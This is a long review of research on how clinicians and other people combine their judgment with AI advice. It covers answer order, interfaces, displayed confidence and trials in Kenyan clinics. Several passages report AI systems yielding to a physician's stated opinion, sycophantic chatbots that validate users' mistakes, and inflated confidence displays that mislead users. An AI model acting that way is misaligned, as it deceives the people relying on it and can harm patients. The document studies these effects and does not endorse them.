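All these results come from recombining answers that people had already given, not from a live trial. The second person in the data didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A specialist who sees only disputed cases will soon realise that the AI has contradicted a colleague, and may side with the colleague out of loyalty. Mixing in some undisputed cases would help prevent this. The datasets also contained only two-way choices. With an open question such as a diagnosis, the second person may give a third answer, and the hospital needs to decide beforehand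 how to handle it.

If a quick test can settle a disagreement, running the test is better than taking a vote. In the invented emergency case, a missed tear could kill the patient, so the disagreement is a good reason to do the scan.

### When a person has to decide

Who should defer to whom depends on accountability and consent as well as accuracy. Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert can answer legally and ethically for a decision in a way that an algorithm can't, and they also cite the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. A patient who agreed to treatment by a physician may not have agreed to let software choose it, and greater accuracy doesn't replace consent. Someone still has to ask the patient, who might well prefer the more accurate method.

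In the pooled datasets, letting an advised person decide instead of the AI produced about 3.5 fewer correct answers per 100. The tie-breaker method lost almost no accuracy, and a person still reached every final answer independently. That is the best argument for the method, because an organisation free to let the AI decide alone would often do at least as well without the extra staff. But if the AI is much more accurate than the people, requiring a human decision reduces accuracy under any of these rules.

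Even if a person gives the answer in every case, the hospital still has to decide who is responsible. In a dispute, the second person's answer can overrule the treating physician, who may then have to carry out a decision she thinks is wrong. The hospital could make the second person responsible for disputed decisions, or treat that person's answer as a formal second opinion and leave the decision with the physician. The second option keeps her responsible but brings back the risk that she will dismiss a correct answer. The hospital also needs legal advice before it chooses a rule, because one law might define oversight as a person having the power to intervene, while another might require a person to make each decision.

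| Rule | Works best when | Does a person make the final decision? | Is the AI's unaltered answer on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person always decides | She is more accurate, knows something the AI doesn't, or judges advice well | Yes | Only if the system saves it before any discussion |
| AI always decides | It is far more accurate and people seldom correct it | No | Yes, if nobody can argue with it first |
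| More confident party decides | Confidence shows who is right in disputes | Only when she is more confident | Yes, if both answer independently |
| Trained selector assigns cases | Long records show stable, visible differences | Only in the cases it gives her | Yes, if both answer independently |
| Second person breaks ties | People are well above chance and a person must decide | Yes | Yes, because the AI answers independently |

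Two of the rules keep a human decision in every case, and both can preserve the AI's own opinion. The tie-breaker method already does this because the AI answers before it receives anyone else's opinion. When the person always decides, the system has to save the AI's first answer, and the information it had, before that person can discuss the case with it. The system should record any later answer separately, without replacing the first. It should then record the final decision, who made it and why. In the emergency case, the record would show that the system had put aortic dissection first, whether or not it later deferred to the physician, and that the physician had chosen to give heparin.

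## Choosing the order and form of the exchange

Saving the AI's first answer protects the pair only if the AI produced it without the person's opinion. That depends on the interface, which controls what the AI receives. The interface also controls when the person sees the AI's answer and what appears beside it. Each of these choices can change all four errors, but most experiments have measured only one or two of those errors.

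### Who answers first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for 70 US physicians to work with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted a written case into the system and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, they wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them in along with the case. The system could also write a synthesis, a table of its own and the physician's diagnoses with the evidence for and against each one. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

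Physicians scored 75% with the usual resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after making their own assessment, and 85% when they consulted it first. Neither order beat the AI alone, which scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median). The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

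Everett and colleagues credit the customised design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chat model had found no significant benefit. But the two groups of physicians also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

The trial also provides evidence that AI can yield to a physician before the two disagree. The system's instructions told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, the researchers compared its supposedly independent lists with physicians' initial diagnoses in 58 instances. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 instances where it had received them, and in one of the 29 where it hadn't. For next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of instances when the AI had received the physician's answers and 24% when it hadn't.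 Lopez and colleagues had found the same effect in simulations. The check used only two of the trial's six patient cases, and nobody scored whether the diagnoses the AI adopted were wrong, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

Neither group provides a value for h, because the AI-first physicians never gave an independent answer and the AI didn't give one in the AI-second group. The AI-second group does show the net effect of the advice. After the physicians saw the AI's output, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

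The physician and the AI can answer independently if the system sends the AI just the facts of the case in one request, saves its answer, and shows it to the physician only after she has written her own. The trial shows that telling the AI to ignore her opinion offers weak protection, but her opinion can't influence the AI if the system never sends it. If the facts can't be separated from her opinion, the prompts described earlier that flag the clinician's uncertainty are a fallback.

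### Does answering first make people harder to persuade?

People may anchor on the first answer they see, meaning that they adjust too little from it. That answer may be the AI's if they see it early or, as noted earlier, their own if they commit to it first. Two studies compared these arrangements and found opposite results.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers straight away, while eight recorded provisional answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Fogliato and colleagues measured both directions on the findings that radiologists usually agree about:

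| | AI's answer shown at once | Person answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

At face value, showing the answer at once gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong, so it helps overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. But the uncertainty is about as large as the differences.

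The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they must have wrongly overridden it in many of the other conflicts. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first didn't take them noticeably longer, but they rated the AI as less useful.

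Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found more agreement when the person answered first. They tested PULSE, an AI that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disorders. PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 57.3% of cases, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone and then reviewed PULSE's answers ("serial" use). Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answers from the start ("concurrent" use).

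Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% for serial use and 45–62% for concurrent use. But the doctors' final results correlated more closely with PULSE's in serial use (0.72–0.88) than in concurrent use (0.29–0.75). In the concurrent group, each doctor's final diagnosis was wrong when PULSE's was right in 7–24% of cases, and right when PULSE's was wrong in 4–17%. In the serial group, the two kinds of case together made up 6–15%. The serial doctors overrode correct advice less often, but they also corrected fewer of PULSE's mistakes.

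The two groups had different doctors, and only the serial group has a record of diagnoses made before AI assistance. Huang and colleagues report that AI assistance corrected 35–47% of that group's initially wrong diagnoses. The value of h was probably higher, because the denominator of that percentage includes cases that PULSE also got wrong.

The size of the AI's advantage and the effort of changing an answer may explain some of the conflict. The junior specialists faced rare diseases with an AI that was far more accurate than they were, and each case needed only one main diagnosis. The radiologists were nearly as accurate as their AI, and reconsidering meant going back through a long list of findings. If so, asking people to answer first is riskiest when they are confident and changing an answer takes a lot of work. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

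If the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises and they reject most of its advice, showing its answer alongside the case is worth trying. If people already accept too much wrong advice, they should answer before they see the AI's answer.

The AI can still yield during the discussion, whoever answers first. The interface can keep the AI's saved answer on the screen, which may help the model as well as the person, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model changed its answer less often when it could see its first one. Ordinary software should build the comparison table from the saved answers, because when Everett and colleagues left that job to the model, it omitted the joint analysis in 10% of the cases where the AI went second.

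### Candidate lists and divided tasks

An interface can show several possible answers instead of one, in the hope that people will notice when the AI's preferred answer is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried this on their 3,957 items by showing raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. On the same items, they also tried dividing the task, with Gemini splitting the question into smaller ones, filling in the answers it was confident about and leaving the rest to the rater.

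| Accuracy of the human vote | Candidate list | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the AI got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters became much less useful as a check on the AI. Without help, either the raters or Sonnet (or both) had the right answer on 78.0% of the items. With the candidate list, that share fell to about 72.4%, which lowers the accuracy that even a perfect rule for choosing between them could reach. The raters also missed more dangers. On detailed plans for household robots that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the divided task.

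These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters or in how the team collected the answers could explain some of the change. "Items the AI got wrong" also refers to the model's answers in a separate run, not to the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web in that run but not while assisting raters. This may partly explain why the list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions.

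The raters' choices from the lists are more direct evidence of what went wrong. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deceptive behaviour and 16% on a test involving values. Picking at random from three candidates would have succeeded about a third of the time, so Sonnet's top candidate must have looked more convincing than the right answer. Xu and colleagues had suspected that people anchor on the first candidate, because the right answers people missed in their two-candidate lists were often second. Position can't explain Shi's result, because the candidates were listed in random order.

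Dividing the task left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Leaving blanks only where the AI has low confidence also means that people aren't asked to fill in the parts it gets confidently wrong, which most need a human check. A better division would leave blank the parts people have done well on in the past.

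Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about bias and fairness, where the AI was often right and people wrong. They suit tasks like these, where few human corrections of the AI could be lost. For other tasks, Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the AI's verdict, citing a fact-checking study by Jain and co-authors in which raters who received only search results and evidence relied on the AI more appropriately.

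### When one AI agrees with the person

A second AI might expose the first one's mistakes, or it might reassure a person who is wrong. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel*, each team gave its own answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs. In 998 cases, the team's own answer was wrong and at least one AI suggested the right one. When one AI gave the right answer and the other repeated the team's wrong one, the team failed to take the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%), compared with 2.0% of the other 967 cases.

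Two AIs that agree could be more persuasive than two that don't, which could explain part of that contrast. But in the published counts, the failure rate was still only about 3% when the AIs disagreed with each other and neither backed the team. The team's confidence doesn't explain the difference either. Among teams confident in their wrong answer, 81.0% kept it when an AI agreed with them and 8.3% kept it when none did.

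This is the most direct evidence that an AI's agreement contributes to wrong override, but it rests on 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%. The comparison is also observational. Wrong answers that both a team and an AI favor may be unusually tempting, which could explain the overrides without the AI's agreement causing them.

When an AI wrongly yields to a physician, she has an AI that agrees with her mistake, as the quiz team did, but her position is worse in two ways. The team's agreeing AI had reached its answer independently, so its agreement was real evidence, though misleading, whereas the agreement of an AI that merely yields adds no information. The team could also still see the right answer from the other AI, while a physician with only one AI may lose sight of it. But she has seen the AI change its answer, so she might discount its agreement. We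 can't tell from the quiz games how much she would.

Agreement from an AI also helps teams keep right answers. Teams that were right gave up their answer in 0.5% of cases when an AI agreed with them and in 12.9% when none did, though the second figure comes from only 62 cases.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured both directions with panels of one, three or five AIs. People predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would be arrested again, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw the panel's predictions and could change their own. Each AI was a simple program that was right 70% of the time. For panels of three, acceptance of the majority's advice depended heavily on whether the vote was unanimous:

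| Task | Accepts correct advice (h): unanimous / split | Accepts wrong advice (f): unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 79% / 40% |
| Rearrest | 54% / 31% | 58% / 25% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 68% / 35% |

Unanimity among the AIs made people accept far more advice, whether correct or wrong, and on two tasks they accepted wrong unanimous advice at least as readily as correct advice. People still did better with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, because a majority of three is right more often than one. Five AIs gave no further benefit, and when they split three to two, people's accuracy didn't improve. Presenting the AIs as human-like made them seem more useful on some tasks but had no average effect on performance.

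Extra AI opinions add little if the AIs make the same mistakes, which is more likely when they have all read "probable heart attack" in the physician's notes. A hospital that shows several AI opinions should get each one from the facts of the case, without the physician's suspected diagnosis, and keep any dissenting answer visible.

### Displayed confidence

People often give an AI's advice less weight than it deserves, and one way to counteract this is to make the AI look surer than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this with questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's mark on the same scale, and could then adjust their own mark. For half of them, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example from 70% to 80%, without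 changing which answer it favoured.

The exaggeration raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A repeat in the UK found gains of 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. The "AI" was the average of earlier participants' answers. It was right on 78–90% of the questions, compared with 64–73% for people alone.

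The method depends on that advantage. Exaggerated confidence makes people more receptive to every answer, right or wrong, so it should raise both h and f. If it raised each by 10 percentage points, the pair would gain about 3.1 correct answers per 100 with the shares from the Seoul middle-ear study (A = 34, H = 3) and 0.8 with those from the ten pooled datasets (A = 21, H = 13). It would lose about 0.3 with the colitis doctors, who were more accurate than their AI. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the gain also rose with the AI's accuracy, from 0.7 points for advice that was 75% accurate to 3.1 points for advice that was 85% accurate. They didn't report h and f separately, so it's unclear how much harm exaggerated confidence did when the AI was wrong.

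The method also misleads the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge this and don't propose it for practical use. Their participants were not experts and got no feedback during the task. A physician who used such a system every day might notice that its "90% sure" answers are right only three times in four, and then discount its accurate figures as well. She also needs an accurate figure to decide whether a dangerous test is worthwhile.

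An honest display could target the same weakness by showing the AI's record on similar cases next to the physician's own. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends something similar, a running record of the AI's successes and failures by subject. In those games, teams that used the AIs' stated confidence to choose between conflicting answers were right only about half the time, though this happened in only about a dozen cases.

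### Explanations and forced reflection

An explanation is useful if it makes correct advice more persuasive than wrong advice, but many explanations make both more persuasive. Shi and colleagues cite experiments, including those of Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones.

The quiz games suggest why. The researchers examined 57 features of the AIs' explanations to see which were associated with right answers and which with the explanations people chose. The best signs of a right answer were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, both as judged by a language model. People tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature that ranked high on both lists. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a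 wrong answer when the explanation cited such clues. These figures don't establish cause, since an AI may find it easier to cite clues when it is right.

The explanation should therefore point to something the physician can check. If she is told that the blood pressure is 25 points lower in one arm, she can measure it again, but a fluent paragraph about how dissection can resemble a heart attack would read equally well if the diagnosis were wrong.

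Other interfaces try to make people think harder before they accept advice. They may require people to give their own answer first, show the AI's answer only on request, or make people wait for it. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which such measures improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but took more time. Researchers designed these measures mainly to reduce over-reliance. If a hospital's main problem is that physicians reject correct advice, a measure that reduces all reliance could make it worse. Asking physicians for a reason before they override the AI would target that problem more directly, but these experiments didn't test that.

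Making the AI's answer available only on request may not be enough to prevent over-reliance either. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for it or it was displayed automatically. People with access were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Because all the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show how many right answers the same people would have gained from good advice. The result is still a reason to let a physician record that she is unsure before the AI's answer appears, so that her doubt can prompt a test even if the AI sounds certain.

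### Matching the interface to the weakness

Collecting the AI's answer from the facts alone takes little effort and makes sense for any pair. The other choices depend on which errors the evaluator has found, and most can increase the opposite error.

| What the measurements show | Interface to try | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answers move towards opinions in the notes | Send the facts alone in a separate request, and save the answer before the AI receives anyone's opinion | AI mistakes caused by removing facts along with the opinions |
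| The AI drops right answers during discussion (high k) | Keep its saved answer on screen, and mark any later change and the information that prompted it | Stubbornness |
| People reject most advice, and the AI is much more accurate (low h, low f) | Show the AI's answer with the case, beside both parties' true records | Over-reliance |
| People accept much wrong advice (high f) | Have the person answer first, and show any dissenting opinion | Wrong override |
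| People can't tell right advice from wrong | Give explanations that cite findings they can check, or let a second person break ties | Over-reliance, if the explanation persuades by its style |
| People keep wrong answers that an AI has confirmed | Show only AI opinions formed without the person's answer, with the evidence for any dissent | Over-reliance on a dissenting AI that is wrong |
| People correct fewer of the AI's mistakes with help than without it | Record an unaided answer before showing candidates, and leave blank the parts people do well | Wrong override |

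## Testing the pair with real users and in service

Testing physicians with recorded advice and an AI with scripted objections can't show a hospital how the two will affect each other in conversation. A physician who notices that the system always agrees with her may start to discount its agreement, while one who doesn't notice may become more confident in a mistake each time the system agrees with it.

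### Four experiments with agreeable chatbots

Researchers have found signs of both reactions, and their results seem to conflict. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, in a version of a classic puzzle. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Participants stated a guess and their confidence in it three times. Between guesses, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

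| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the person's guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to validate people's thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The random group had the most dropouts, but dropouts are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

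The default chatbot misled people with true examples. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, only 16 three-number sequences go up by two, while 1,000 consist entirely of even numbers. If the chatbot drew sequences at random from those the rule allows, 8-10-12 would be about 62 times more likely under "goes up by two" than under "all even" (1,000 ÷ 16). A sensible person who assumes random drawing will therefore become much more confident in the wrong rule. But a chatbot that picks sequences to suit the person's guess could show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is not evidence for either one. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that users who make this mistake get no closer to the truth on average, while each becomes more confident in their initial guess. A yield rate would miss this problem because the chatbot never gives up a right answer.

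Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic task in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asking 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that validated their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. They brought similar numbers of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, but they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% from the corrective one.

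Seventeen of the 24 students noticed no difference in agreeableness, and some blamed their own questions for the poorer answers. The corrective chatbot didn't always persuade students either. One student believed that a model with only six inputs couldn't be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data). The chatbot correctly said the model was overfitting, but the student dismissed this and later rated the chatbot as unreliable. A less agreeable AI gives people more chances to make wrong overrides like this one.

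A third experiment looked at how people's mistakes get into the AI's advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. For every four extra wrong items in people's first rankings, the AI recommended about one more wrong item. The more of a person's errors the AI repeated, the worse the final ranking was. The paper reports no rankings by GPT-4o alone, so some of the repeated errors may be ones it would have made anyway.

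Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a much more encouraging result with a larger sample. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money, forecasting share prices and updating probabilities. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making a final choice.

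The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On the tasks with right answers, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The more sycophantic AI brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no AI.

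When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82% wrongly expected the AI to drive people apart. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on intuition about how its own staff will react.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the conflict comes from the comparison group.

| Experiment | Compared with | What the AI supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | An AI that ignored people's guesses | Examples that suited the guess | Fewer people found the rule, and confidence rose |
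| Bo and colleagues | A more corrective chatbot | Help that built on misconceptions | Almost no improvement in the programs |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | People with less specific training | Rankings that repeated some of people's errors | Errors carried through to final rankings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Facts and arguments, slanted towards the leaning | Opposed choices moved closer, and accuracy rose |

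Slanted advice can be better than no advice and still worse than advice without the slant. Batista and Griffiths had no group without AI, so people may have managed no more than 5.9% alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group and also compared two AIs. The more sycophantic one brought people together less, which fits the other experiments. A hospital's own trial therefore needs a group using the repaired AI, a group using the current AI to show whether the repair did anything, and a group using no AI to show whether the AI is worth having.

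The amount of new information matters too. In the number puzzle, people could learn from almost nothing except the chatbot's sequences, so choosing those to fit the person's guess made them nearly useless. An AI that explains a share-price forecast supplies facts the person may not have considered, even if it emphasises the favourable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that opposed choices moved closer together when the AI gave a greater share of opposing arguments or stated more facts, but that the time people spent chatting made no difference.

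Tasks also differ in how much they lead users to state their opinions. In pilot studies by Bo and colleagues, the agreeable and corrective chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". In the main experiment, the researchers encouraged students to state their theories first, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to agree with.

Experience with AI may help people allow for its sycophancy. Opposed choices moved closer together among people who used AI at least weekly, and Bo and colleagues found, in a study of only 24 students, that the agreeable chatbot harmed frequent users' beliefs less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people correct for the sycophancy they are used to, and make mistakes when an AI is more sycophantic than they expect. If so, an update that changes how agreeable a system is could mislead even its regular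 users.

The convergence result should be interpreted carefully, because moving towards the opposite view is good only for people who started out wrong. The published summary figures can't be converted into h and f, because many of the 30 decisions had no right answer and the figures don't separate people who started right from those who started wrong.

The word "sycophancy" covers both what an AI answers and how it phrases the answer. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment under way at MIT that varies the two separately. "Numerical" sycophancy moves the answer towards the user's belief, while "verbal" sycophancy adds flattery and reassurance. The distinction could matter a great deal for wrong override, because a kind tone might help people accept a correction they would reject from a blunt AI.

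### How a repair overshoots

Making an overly agreeable AI disagree more may not fix the problem. In the number puzzle, 14.1% of people found the rule when the chatbot deliberately contradicted their guesses, about half the rate for the chatbot that ignored their guesses. A chatbot that always contradicts the user still bases what it shows on the user's opinion. This is another reason to collect the AI's answer when it has been given only the facts.

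Training users can reduce one sign of sycophancy without making their final answers more accurate, so measuring that sign alone can make the training look successful. Koyuturk and colleagues showed everyone a short video on AI and sycophancy, then taught one group general prompting skills and the other ways to resist sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt. After the second kind of training, the AI was much less likely to mirror people's rankings by putting their wrong items in the same positions. But it repeated just as many of those items, and final rankings were no more accurate. That group had also started with more mirroring than the other, so part of the drop may have happened without the training.

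The most dangerous way to overcorrect is to teach people to trust an AI that later goes wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, they were right 73% of the time without AI. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when clinicians also saw images showing what the model had relied on.

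Those explanations should have exposed the biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes images that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Yet the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, and that gain could be due to chance.

At these averages, the benefit of AI without explanations outweighs the harm only if fewer than about one case in five comes from the biased model:

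2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%

Suppose a hospital runs a campaign that makes its clinicians twice as responsive to all advice, which doubles both effects. Accuracy rises to about 79% while the AI is sound, and the campaign looks like a success. If an update then introduces a bias of this kind, accuracy falls to about 50%, compared with 62% without the campaign. A trial that used only the sound model would not have revealed this risk.

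Staff may not report that an AI is misleading them, because they may not notice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that physicians rarely noticed when an AI was steering them wrongly. Their finding, and the students' failure to tell the two chatbots apart, mean that a satisfaction survey or a complaints inbox can't replace testing.

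### Reporting results at every level of AI quality

An average over good and bad advice can hide this kind of danger. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes joint activity testing, which avoids the problem by reporting separately how people perform when the AI does well, when it struggles and when it fails. The evaluator selects realistic cases that cover this range and has people work through them with and without the AI.

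Morey and colleagues used the method with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Some cases came with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, some with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, some with both and some with neither. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they rated the real emergencies higher than the other cases.

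Nurses performed 53–67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with its most misleading ones. Performance can drop by more than 100% because nurses can end up rating stable patients as more concerning than emergencies. Nurses could have corrected the AI on some cases that it struggled with and they handled easily alone, but its misleading predictions led them to get those cases wrong.

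Suppose nine cases in ten came with the best predictions and one in ten with the worst. Using the midpoint of each range, the average would still be a gain of about 43%. A hospital that saw only that average might never learn that its nurses were overlooking emergencies.

The method measures what happens when the AI's first answer is good or bad. To cover wrong yielding too, an evaluator could vary what the AI does after an objection. In the opening emergency case, some physicians would argue with a system that keeps ranking aortic dissection first, and others with one that gives in. The evaluator would record each physician's diagnosis and confidence, and whether she orders the scan. This would directly test whether an AI that gives in also discourages people from checking. As with scripted objections, the test needs cases where the physician is right and the AI is wrong.

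Morey and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are slow, expensive and hard to design. They warn against simply patching each failure a test reveals, because patches can create new weaknesses and no test finds everything. They would prefer evaluations to help people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

### Ignored warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tracked what its staff do with AI advice more closely than most organisations. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. In February 2024, the network added AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, to its electronic records. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice.

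In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use of the AI tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mainly consulted it on difficult or unclear cases. A clinician who is confident and wrong sees no reason to click, and so never sees an answer that might contradict their own. The researchers therefore recommend looking for alternatives to this click-to-consult design.

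Even clinicians who did ask the AI often did not follow its good advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. In 362, the AI gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan. Overall, clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

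The 58% means only that harmful advice also appeared, in full or in part, in the clinician's final notes. The two percentages therefore shouldn't be read as h and f, which would suggest that clinicians' judgment of advice did more harm than good. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. In that situation, the clinician made the error before the AI confirmed it. The AI had read the notes before it answered, so nobody can tell whether it would have made the same mistake without them.

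In January 2025, Penda changed the interface so that the tool checked the notes in the background whenever a clinician finished a section, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal triggered a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could keep her plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the change over 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and helped to run it. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the alerts, and ran the tool silently for the others to record which alerts they would have seen.

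Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last signal on any part of the visit was still red. At first, the new interface made little difference, with rates of 35–40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda's staff found that responses were arriving too slowly and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. Penda sped up the software, coached people to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% for clinicians with alerts and stayed at 40% for the others.

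Clinical errors followed a similar course. In the first month, clinicians with alerts made about 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, differences that could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, the reductions were 16% and 13%. Because the technical fixes and the coaching came close together, the study can't show how much each contributed. Visits were also longer for clinicians with alerts, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for the others.

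The left-in-red rate is a useful warning light, but it would make a poor target. It measures whether people satisfied the AI, and the AI is sometimes wrong. Independent physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of the visits left in red for diagnosis, so in the other 54%, the clinician may have been right to leave the alert unresolved. Pushing the rate towards zero could turn many of those justified overrides into over-reliance. (The reviewers often disagreed with each other, so both percentages are rough.)

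A change from red to green may also mean either that the clinician corrected the plan or that she added a sentence that persuaded the AI to drop a valid warning. One clinician had the opposite problem, complaining that the tool kept flagging injections in red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. The tool appears to have wrongly kept its warning, but the case would count against the clinician in the rate.

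A later trial suggests that the gains in quality of care may not lead to large gains in health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients and again randomised clinicians, this time without extra incentives to follow the advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range extended from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

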